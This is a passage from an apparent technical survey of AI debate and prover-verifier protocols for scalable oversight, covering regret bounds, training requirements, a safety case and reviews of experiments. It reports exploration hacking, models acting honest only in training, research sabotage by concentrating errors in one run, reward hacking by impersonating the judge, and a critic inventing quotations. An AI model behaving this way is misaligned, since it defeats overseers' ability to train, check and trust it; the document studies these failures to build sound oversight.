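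Experiments that compare protocols may also overstate how reliable people are. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods seemed to succeed. They found that the human evaluators had probably done well partly because they knew things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

Another approach is to correct for mistakes instead of tolerating them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists as an open problem whether giving more weight to confident raters would improve training. This could reduce the effect of guesses, but not of confident errors. In *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose modeling what evaluators believe an AI system is doing. If evaluators approve of an action because they misunderstand it, such a model could separate what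 they value from what they got wrong. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of large AI models to mimic those beliefs, and work out when the feedback still leaves people's values ambiguous.

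## What each guarantee asks of training

Debate could still fail even if people judged every question correctly and every truth had a stable argument, because proving that an honest strategy exists doesn't show that training will find it. Training runs debates and shifts the models' weights slightly towards whatever they did when they won, rather than searching through all strategies. How well training has to work depends on the guarantee.

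### One honest strategy against every opponent

The least demanding case is a protocol in which one honest strategy H wins with probability at least c against every opponent, as in doubly-efficient debate. Take the debater with the correct answer. Over a training run it plays a changing series of strategies A₁, A₂, … against a changing series of opponents B₁, B₂, …. Let u(A, B) be the probability that A beats B. The debater's average regret against honest play is

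r = average of u(H, B_t) − average of u(A_t, B_t).

Each u(H, B_t) is at least c, so

average of u(A_t, B_t) ≥ c − r.

This guarantee holds even if neither side converges. The opponent may be badly trained, erratic or hostile. The debater only has to do nearly as well as honest play would have done against the same opponents.

When human answers are fixed, c is 1, and a regret of 1% means that the correct side wins at least 99% of its training debates. When human answers vary at random, c is 3/5, and the same regret guarantees only 59%. Taking a majority verdict after training may not help, because 59% is an average over questions, and the correct side could always win on 59% of them and always lose on the rest. Developers would have to reward whoever wins most of about 130 debates on the same question during training. That raises c to about 99%, so a regret of 1% guarantees 98%.

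A similar argument limits Alice's wrong answers in sensitivity-based debate, if every question has a stable argument. Her honest strategy always wins, so with a regret of r_A she wins at least 1 − r_A of her debates. If she answers a share w of the questions wrongly, Bob's lottery would win at least w/ρ^d of the debates, so a Bob with a regret of r_B wins at least w/ρ^d − r_B. The two shares add up to 1, which gives

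w ≤ (r_A + r_B) × ρ^d.

This is the same limit as for debaters close to equilibrium, but it also covers debaters who never settle. With ρ = 4 and three levels, keeping wrong answers below 1% requires the two regrets to add up to less than 1/6,400. If developers run 293 debates for each reward and count Alice as losing if she loses any of them, the regrets may add up to about 1%.

All these figures are averages over a training run, but developers release one version of a model, which may guarantee less than the average does. In the betting game with coins in two hands, if both players adjust their probabilities in small steps towards whatever currently pays more, the probabilities cycle. If the chooser starts by picking the right hand half the time and the hider starts at its best mixture, the chooser's probability of picking the right hand swings between 1/2 and 1/6. Its average is 1/3, which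 guarantees two thirds of a coin, but a chooser whose training stops at 1/6 is guaranteed only one third of a coin.

Developers could avoid an unlucky stopping point by picking a saved version at random from the whole run. On average, this version wins with probability at least c − r_A − r_B against any fixed opponent B, where r_A and r_B are the two sides' regrets. If it did worse, the training opponent would have gained more than r_B by playing B throughout. So a guarantee against opponents not seen in training requires the training opponent to be well trained.

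### When Bob has to keep up with Alice

In prover-estimator debate, Alice has an honest strategy that does well against every Bob, so the same argument applies to her. Bob's side is harder, because the theorem provides a good reply to each Alice and not one strategy for all of them. A low regret against a fixed strategy is therefore not enough. Bob has to stay close to his best reply while Alice changes. If he is within α of it on average, and η is the theorem's allowance for error, then

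w ≤ (η + α + r_A) × ρ^(d+1).

With ρ = 4 and two levels, keeping wrong answers below 1% means keeping the sum in brackets below 1/6,400. A single update to Alice could raise the sum to this limit. Suppose Bob is playing his best reply, and an update changes Alice's moves in a share δ of debates. Her payoff in a debate can vary by about 2.6 points, so the update can lower Bob's payoff by 2.6δ and raise what his best reply would earn by another 2.6δ. In the worst case, changing her moves in one debate out of 34,000 is enough to reach the limit.

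Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend several updates to Bob for every update to Alice, so that she learns only from debates in which his play is close to his best reply. They don't say how many updates Bob needs. To get Bob's estimates, they suggest sampling a language model's answer several times or reading the probability it gives to each answer.

Bob may learn slowly. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that a model can learn from known correct answers to write critiques that convince an AI judge, but that it learns slowly, perhaps because the judge is noisy and hard to sway. If Bob learns slowly, Alice's training is also delayed under the recommended schedule.

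### When only some equilibria are honest

If a protocol has both honest and dishonest equilibria, training must also reach an honest one. The small game from the start of the report shows how training can fail to do so. Let x be the probability that the prover lies and y the probability that the opponent challenges. Without a penalty for exposed lies, the prover's payoff is x(1 − y). The prover gains by raising x whenever y is below 1, and the opponent gains by raising y whenever x is above 0.

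If both adjust in small steps of the same size, x² + (1 − y)² stays constant. Suppose the prover starts out lying 10% of the time (x = 0.1) and the opponent challenges half of all claims (y = 0.5), which makes the constant 0.26. Training stops when the opponent challenges everything, at which point x is √0.26, or about 51%. This is an equilibrium, but the prover now lies about five times as often as at the start and has no incentive to lie less.

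A penalty of 1 makes every equilibrium honest. From the same starting point, the prover then stops lying altogether, and the opponent ends up challenging 60% of claims.

In other games, learners may not reach an equilibrium at all. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) reviews results showing that no learning rule that ignores the other players' payoffs is guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium in every game. It also reports that where there are several equilibria, noisy learners who adjust independently tend towards the one that is safest if others deviate, even if another would give everyone a higher payoff. Zero-sum debate partly avoids the first problem, because the average play of two low-regret learners always approaches an equilibrium.

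### Algorithms that keep regret low

Standard low-regret algorithms keep a score for every possible move, which is impossible when a move can be any passage of text. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies learners that instead call an optimisation oracle, a black box that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has played so far.

Always playing that reply is a bad idea because an opponent can predict it. In the coin game, a chooser who always picks the hand that would have paid more so far wins nothing against a hider who knows this and uses the other hand. If there are N possible moves, no efficient algorithm that relies on exact best replies can guarantee a total regret much below √N. For statements of 1,000 bits, √N is 2⁵⁰⁰, so the guarantee is useless.

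An older algorithm called Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader solves this problem by adding a random amount to each move's past total and then playing the move with the highest result. Its average regret over T debates is at most about √(ln N / T), ignoring a constant factor. For 1,000-bit statements, ln N is 693, so reaching 1% regret takes about 7 million debates. Chen and colleagues (2023) extend the method to a second kind of regret, which matters mainly in games that are not zero-sum. They also tried adding noise to debates between GPT-3.5 models, but did not train them.

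We can infer little from these results about how long real debate training would take. A strategy for a whole debate involves much more than one statement. If the possible moves are all the settings of a network with a billion 16-bit weights, ln N is up to about 11 billion, and the same formula gives 110 trillion debates. The formula assumes that the learner starts with no idea which strategies are good, so a pretrained model might need far fewer debates.

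The oracle is also a strong assumption. In the debate about RSA-2048, for example, an oracle that always found the best reply would factor the number. The theory therefore shows how to learn once a debater can find good replies, but not how to find them, and training by gradient descent has to do both.

### Trying the honest strategy at all

Reinforcement learning (training by reward) can only strengthen what a model already does sometimes. If a debater tries an honest line of argument with probability p, it takes about 1/p debates before training can reward that line once. If the line consists of ten unfamiliar moves and the debater makes each with probability one in ten, p is one in 10 billion.

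Developers can help a model learn the honest strategy sooner when they know a program for it. In doubly-efficient debate, they could write out honest debates on questions with known answers and have the model imitate them before it starts to compete. It is harder to write examples of Bob's estimates in prover-estimator debate, because nobody can carry out the procedure that the proof uses to produce them.

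A model might also avoid a strategy on purpose to keep training from strengthening it, which is called exploration hacking. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to underperform selectively, and these models then resisted reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks. The paper also reports that current frontier models can reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they have enough information about their training.

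Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, call for "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that a model is not passing up much reward. This amounts to an upper limit on regret that includes strategies the model never plays. They do not yet know how to get such guarantees. One idea is to train another model to predict how much more reward further exploration would bring, and another is to sample a trusted model many times and see how much better its best attempt does.

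They also propose holding Alice fixed while training Bob further. If her reward hardly falls, they take this as evidence that she was not exploration hacking. More directly, it shows that Bob was already close to his best reply. This test cannot reveal a better strategy that Alice never tried. To look for one, developers would have to train Alice while holding Bob fixed, and if she resists training, she could resist this too.

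Developers can't detect a training failure from total reward either, because in a zero-sum game the two debaters' rewards always add up to the same amount, even if both are copies of one model and Bob never challenges Alice's lies. Developers have to compare each debater's reward with what it could have earned in that role.

Buhl and colleagues still think exploration hacking is easier to tackle than scheming in general, because forgone reward is fairly well defined. This helps only if the reward is accurate. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them, for example with word limits.

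### A critic that knows what the prover knows

Bob doesn't need to know where the flaws are for his lottery in sensitivity-based debate, but his estimates in prover-estimator debate are reliable only if he knows as much about where the flaws are as Alice does. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving described this as a "B knows what A knows" invariant, so it has to hold throughout training.

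Each update to Alice could leave her knowing something that Bob does not. Using one network for both roles would share new knowledge automatically, but an update meant for Bob would then change Alice too, and the recommended schedule requires her to stay fixed while he catches up. Separate networks solve that problem, but one can learn things the other does not. Letting Bob read Alice's reasoning, as Irving suggested, helps only if her written reasoning reflects what she knows.

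### How often a lie affects the reward

Suppose an argument has d levels with q subclaims at each, and a single false leaf. If Bob picks subclaims uniformly at random, he finds the false leaf about once in q^d debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out that this is too rare for efficient training, and that their protocol needs only about ρ^d debates to produce a useful signal. With three levels of 99 subclaims and ρ = 4, that is 64 debates instead of about 970,000.

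The figure of ρ^d suits sensitivity-based debate particularly well, because a single loss there is a clear signal of a lie.

In prover-estimator debate, random variation in the payoffs can hide the advantage of telling the truth. In the example with 16 leaves, where ρ^d is 16, a lie earns 0 on average and a truthful answer earns 1/64. If a lying Alice bets "too high" in the last round, her payoff varies so much that even over 240 debates, the typical random error in her average is as large as this difference. Training might therefore reward the lie for a long time before the advantage became clear.

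Doubly-efficient debate with fixed human answers gives the strongest training signal, because an honest Bob exposes every lie in a single debate. It gives this signal only for arguments that the debaters can write out in full.

### Are dominant strategies easier to train?

Li and colleagues write that in practice, training for dominant strategies is "much more stable and tractable" than training for Stackelberg equilibria, but they offer no experiment or reference for this. The results above allow a partial test of the claim, done here for ρ = 4 and two levels.

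| | Sensitivity-based debate | Prover-estimator debate |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on wrong answers | (r_A + r_B) × 16 | (η + α + r_A) × 64 |
| Sum in brackets that allows 1% wrong answers | 1/1,600 | 1/6,400 |
| What Bob has to learn | A fixed lottery | The best reply to the current Alice |
| Can developers program Bob instead? | Yes, if the rule is simple | No known way |

The last two rows matter most. Computing Bob's lottery for a majority vote takes one division, so developers could program it and train only Alice. She would then face an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem because Bob, unlike an opponent who learns alongside her, would stay fixed. Garrido-Merchán explains that a learner can treat other players as part of a fixed environment only while they are not changing.

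This advantage comes from Bob having a fixed, known strategy rather than from dominance. His lottery is not dominant in a single debate, so a Bob trained to win would learn to exploit Alice's habits, for example by always choosing the subclaim she usually lies about. She would then lie about other subclaims, and the two could keep changing strategies in response to each other, as in the coin game. When the rule is too complicated for Bob to calculate the lottery, developers may have to train him and accept this risk.

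Dominance doesn't guarantee a strong incentive for honesty either. Alice always wins with an honest answer, but with ρ^d = 16, a lie can win 15 times out of 16. In an argument halved ten times, where ρ^d is 1,024, a lie can win 99.9% of debates. Honesty then raises her win rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, and the model has to try the honest strategy often enough for that difference in reward to affect training.

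In the small game without a penalty, the dominant strategy was to lie, and the prover's probability of lying only ever rose. This is evidence that training favors dominant strategies, so the claim by Li and colleagues is plausible when the rule is simple and ρ^d is small. Testing it in other cases would require training both protocols on the same task.

### From training to use

Buhl and colleagues combine these requirements into a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, sends back something like a research paper, and is then reset. Developers would have to defend four claims:

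1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share ε′ of cases.
3. During use, the share of mistakes stays below a slightly higher limit ε.
4. Mistakes at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim has the least support. Developers can see whether training has levelled off, but not whether it did so near a global equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues support the claim by pointing out that computers can solve Stackelberg games in polynomial time when all the payoffs fit in a table. They acknowledge that debate is not such a game, and that training could get stuck far from the best strategies. If the regret argument is right, some protocols may need only a weaker version of the first claim. When one honest strategy beats every opponent, low regret for the debater on the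 correct side is enough to make verdicts accurate on average during training, even if training never reaches an equilibrium. Exploration hacking would undermine this weaker version too.

The second claim relied on the original theorem for prover-estimator debate, which has since been corrected. The corrected theorem can replace it, but applies only to questions with stable arguments that Alice can find and defend.

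The third claim concerns generalisation. A low error rate in training doesn't necessarily carry over to a different mix of questions. Suppose a model gets every question of one type wrong and all others right. If that type makes up 1% of training questions but 20% of real work, the error rate will rise from 1% to 20%. A model might also behave honestly only while it believes it is in training.

Buhl and colleagues would therefore keep training the agent while it is in use. Debates would assess every answer and action, and developers would update the model after every k of them. Let L be the most that a single bad decision can cost. Ignoring constants, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, is then at most

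L × (k√T + ε′T).

The first term comes from adapting to new situations, and the second comes from mistakes that the debates do not correct. Only the first becomes small per decision as T grows. With k = 100 and ε′ = 1%, the second term is larger from about 100 million decisions onwards.

Training on every action would take far too many human judgements, so a model that imitates human judges would decide these debates. This model could also be wrong or deceptive, so developers would have to check it too. Jacob Pfau, who co-authored the paper, argued in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that language models already generalise well enough to be useful from checkable questions to looser ones. In his view, the practical value of debate depends on how much effort it takes to make this generalisation more reliable.

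For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about the remaining mistakes and ask how many the agent would need to sabotage its research. A low average error rate may not prevent this. Over 100 runs of 1,000 actions each, a 1% error rate allows 1,000 bad actions, enough to fill one run. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for runs to coordinate, but a model could still save its mistakes for a single run. Frequent updates limit the damage if the debates catch the bad actions, because training can then respond after about k of them.

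This only works if no small number of actions can do serious harm, because an update after a catastrophic action comes too late. Buhl and colleagues suggest holding the debates on candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, but they are far from confident that this would be enough.

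## Experiments that trained such games

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models to play prover-estimator debate. The paper describes this as the first end-to-end experiment of this kind. The models did not learn to play well. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed.

### Prover-estimator debate with small models

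The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that one option was right. Alice, the prover, and Bob, the estimator, debated it until they reached a subclaim simple enough to judge. Larger commercial models (GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) then judged that subclaim several times, and the majority decided.

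Alice and Bob started from the same one-billion-parameter Llama model but trained separately. Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per claim. Bob learned after every iteration by reducing his Brier score, the squared gap between his probabilities and the judged truth. Alice learned only after every fifth iteration. She earned more reward when she exposed subclaims that Bob had misjudged and when her argument led to a correct answer. A penalty kept her from drifting far from the original model.

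For comparison, Guan and Hou ran debates between untrained models on 300 held-out questions. Bob's scores fluctuated widely both with and without training, but slightly less with it. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her distance from the original model barely changed. The paper also describes two other baselines, a single model that answers directly and a conventional two-sided debate, but gives no results for them.

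Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the larger one took four days for 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the three-billion model, Alice's first subclaim did not represent the main claim, and her next had no direct connection to the first. Bob answered close to 50% every time, even though he could read the passage.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between incentives and optimisation, in which a game can reward honesty at equilibrium without giving gradient-based training a useful signal. In their account, incoherent subclaims make the judges' verdicts noisy, the noise keeps Bob from learning, and Alice then has no clear weakness to exploit. They consider the failure structural and not a matter of scale.

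Their evidence can't distinguish between the two explanations. Alice was updated once every five iterations, so she had at most 20 updates in 100 iterations, too few to show much about where longer training would lead. Guan and Hou also write in their abstract that agents "converge to degenerate strategies", but a prover that barely changed has not converged on any strategy.

### Whether the experiment tested the theorem

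The set-up differed from the game in the theorem in several ways.

| In the corrected theorem | In the experiment |
|---|---|
| Alice chooses whether to answer "yes" or "no" | Alice defends a claim that someone else has supplied |
| A fixed rule turns the answers to subclaims into an answer to the claim, and honest arguments are stable | Subclaims drift away from the claim, and nothing measures stability |
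| Bob gives a joint distribution over all the answers | Bob gives a probability for each subclaim |
| Bob is close to his best reply | Bob is right about 60% of the time |
| Bob's payoff is the negative of Alice's | Bob minimises his Brier score, and Alice has a separate reward |

The labels may also have been wrong, because the verdict on the last claim determined the labels of every claim above it on the path. A claim that needs all of its subclaims can be false even if the one examined is true.

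Alice's negative rewards are further evidence that this game was different from the theorem's, where she can always avoid a loss by betting 0 in every round. A prover that keeps losing must be playing badly or playing for other rewards, and both seem likely here.

So the result is evidence against this way of training, not against the theorem, and Guan and Hou say that it does not refute the framework. An experiment would challenge the theorem only if the questions had stable arguments, Bob played close to his best reply, and Alice still gained from wrong answers. The experiment used the 2025 version of the protocol, since their paper appeared a month before the correction. This hardly matters, because the error concerned subtle correlations between estimates, and Bob had not learned to make even rough estimates.

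The experiment also didn't test obfuscated arguments. The debates were shallow, and nobody planted hidden flaws in them. Alice's reward encouraged her to exploit Bob, but she learned too little to serve as a trained adversary. Guan and Hou propose fixing one part at a time. They would first make the verdicts reliable, then collect coherent subclaims, then train Bob alone until his estimates improve. They would train both sides together and look for hidden flaws only after those steps.

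### Debate before a weaker judge

Training worked much better in a simpler game. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Alice solves a competition-style maths problem, Bob writes a short critique, and a weaker model judges whether her final answer is right. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward.) The judge votes eight times, and Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favor, while Bob gets the rest. A single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model plays both roles, and the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stays fixed. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

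Alice's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7% with debate, compared with 72.6% with a judge but no critic and 77.3% with training on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. Its two-point gain over the judge alone is small, and the paper acknowledges that its statistics overstate the certainty because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent.

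Without a critic, Alice's accuracy fell after its peak while her reward kept rising. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and 30% of the way through training she did this in about 90% of her answers. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With debate, her accuracy stayed near its peak. This is useful when nobody knows the right answers, because developers then can't tell when to stop training.

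Some of this stability may come from slower learning. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. However, preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than runs without one, which suggests that Bob's training also helped.

### An opponent that learned to beat correct answers

Testing a guarantee against every opponent requires holding the honest side fixed, training an opponent to beat it, and measuring how often the opponent succeeds. Debate training does part of this automatically, because whenever Alice is right, Bob earns his reward by persuading the judge that she is wrong.

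In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and he soon won on almost every problem. Alice could already solve nearly two thirds of the problems when training began, so he must have been winning against many correct answers, and honest play guaranteed her very little with this judge. Limits of 50 to 150 words restored the balance, but they also keep Bob from explaining subtle errors properly. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also describes a concurrent project on easier maths problems, in which solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to persuade the judge with spurious objections.

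The theorems on doubly-efficient debate rely on a verifier that checks a single step by fixed rules. The judge in this experiment reads a whole solution and a critique and then forms an opinion, so the experiment shows how debate can help a fallible judge but doesn't test those theorems.

Bob did not become honest. His default instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and he often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, and he also quibbled over the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question. Giving Alice a rebuttal with this weakened judge brought her accuracy almost back to the level she reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal.

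In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and her accuracy recovered to a similar peak. The researchers acknowledge that this is a mild test, because an instruction is easier to unlearn than a disposition learned in training.

To see whether learning had settled, the researchers also paired versions of Alice and Bob from nearby points in the same run, at most 5% of training apart. Alice seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through and Bob about 25%, with no clear cycles. But versions that close together behave much alike, so a new Bob trained only against the final Alice might still find a weakness that the original Bob missed.

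Earlier work had assigned the debaters their sides. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models on debates the models had held with themselves about QuALITY passages. AI judges answered more accurately when the debaters had been trained to win, but training a lone persuader did not improve accuracy. The honest debater faced a practised liar, since the same model learned to argue both sides. But the researchers measured the judge's average accuracy, which could rise even if a specially trained liar could still win on some questions.

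### Training a verifier against liars

In games with a single prover, the verifier can learn as well, and the outcome depends on who commits first. Anil and colleagues proved in 2021 that the game fails if the prover commits first, because it can then choose messages that reveal little about whether a claim is true, and the verifier can only respond as well as those messages allow. A verifier that commits first can require proofs it can check. The researchers also showed on a small example that gradient-based methods can find good proof protocols in games where the verifier moves first or both sides move at once.

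*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) scaled this up to GPT-4-family models and grade-school maths. A large model plays two provers. The "helpful" prover is rewarded for correct, convincing solutions, and the "sneaky" prover for wrong but convincing ones. A smaller verifier is trained on known answers to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The provers then train against the new verifier, and the cycle repeats.

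This comes closer to testing soundness, because the sneaky prover trains specifically to get false answers accepted. Kirchner and colleagues also attacked the verifiers with separate sneaky-only methods, and later verifiers were harder to fool. As training went on, people with limited time judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately but the sneaky prover's less accurately, so the training that strengthened the verifier also made the sneaky prover better at deceiving people.

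They prove that an equilibrium in which the verifier leads gives perfect completeness and soundness, but the proof assumes that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions. No language model can represent every such function. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this and add that there is no guarantee of finding such an equilibrium efficiently with neural networks. They aimed instead for an approximate, local one.

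Training a model to write checkable solutions also lowers its accuracy. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid this loss by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns to find the right answer, and a translator rewrites the solution in a form the verifier can check, without changing the answer. With a seven-billion-weight Llama model, the solver reached 57.0% on a grade-school maths test and the translated solutions 56.9%. Their version of the older method reached 22.3%, though they note that this may be partly because the model did no reasoning before writing its proof.

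Their design usefully tests soundness by restarting the sneaky translator from the original model in every round and training it against a verifier that no longer changes. The translator needed more training to find convincing false solutions in the second round than in the first, so the verifier had become more robust. But it still found them, and soundness requires that none exist. Kim and Lee report two rounds, so it is unclear how much more training the translator would need in later ones. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

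### Average accuracy and stubborn failures

Hammond and Adam-Day compared several kinds of game on the same tasks. For the version with one prover and many messages, they prove that a prover and verifier form a valid proof system exactly when they are at an approximate equilibrium in which the verifier leads. In this theorem, the players' losses depend on the worst question, not the average one.

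Hammond and Adam-Day's first task was to decide whether two small graphs are the same apart from the labels on their points. The verifier can pick a point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. In the one-prover game, verifiers learned to classify valid cases almost perfectly. Debate brought no improvement. The researchers attribute this mainly to the task, because this questioning strategy is harder to learn with several provers.

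The second task was to find subtle bugs in Python programs. GPT-4o played the provers and GPT-4o mini the verifier. In each of eight rounds, the researchers fine-tuned the models on earlier exchanges in which the verifier had been right. Every game did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone. The largest gains, around 11%, came from the one-prover game and from a version in which the verifier questions two cooperating provers separately.

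To estimate worst-case performance, Hammond and Adam-Day ran each test program ten times and counted those on which the verifier was wrong every time. Most games produced far fewer such failures than a verifier trained alone, and the game with two cooperating provers produced the fewest. Debate did particularly well on this measure when the correct label replaced some of the verifier's guesses during training.

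The measure picks out programs that almost always fool the verifier. A program that fools the verifier half the time will do so in all ten runs only about once in 1,024 attempts, so the count nearly always misses it. The provers trained alongside the verifier, and no new prover trained against the finished verifier. The code experiment also did not use reinforcement learning or the methods the paper describes for reaching a verifier-led equilibrium. The results show better performance on difficult cases, but they don't establish the theorem's guarantee.

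### A verifier that does not need to learn

Amit and colleagues avoided the problem of testing a learned verifier by writing one by hand. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer. The proofs are short. To show that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, it is enough to check that 6 divides both and that 3 × 30 − 84 = 6. The equation implies that any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides 6, so no common divisor is larger than 6.

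A verifier that checks these facts will reject any false answer, even from a model trained to deceive it, so an experiment only has to measure how often the model proves true ones. This is the strongest guarantee in any of these experiments, but it applies to by far the narrowest task.

Amit and colleagues also proposed rewarding a model whenever the verifier accepts its proof. They say the now widespread practice of training models on automatically checkable answers grew out of this method. The checker in such training is not always a proof verifier. In the maths debates, the checker that set the 77.3% ceiling compared each answer with a known solution. This check is impossible on the questions where developers would most want a debate, because those questions have no known solution.
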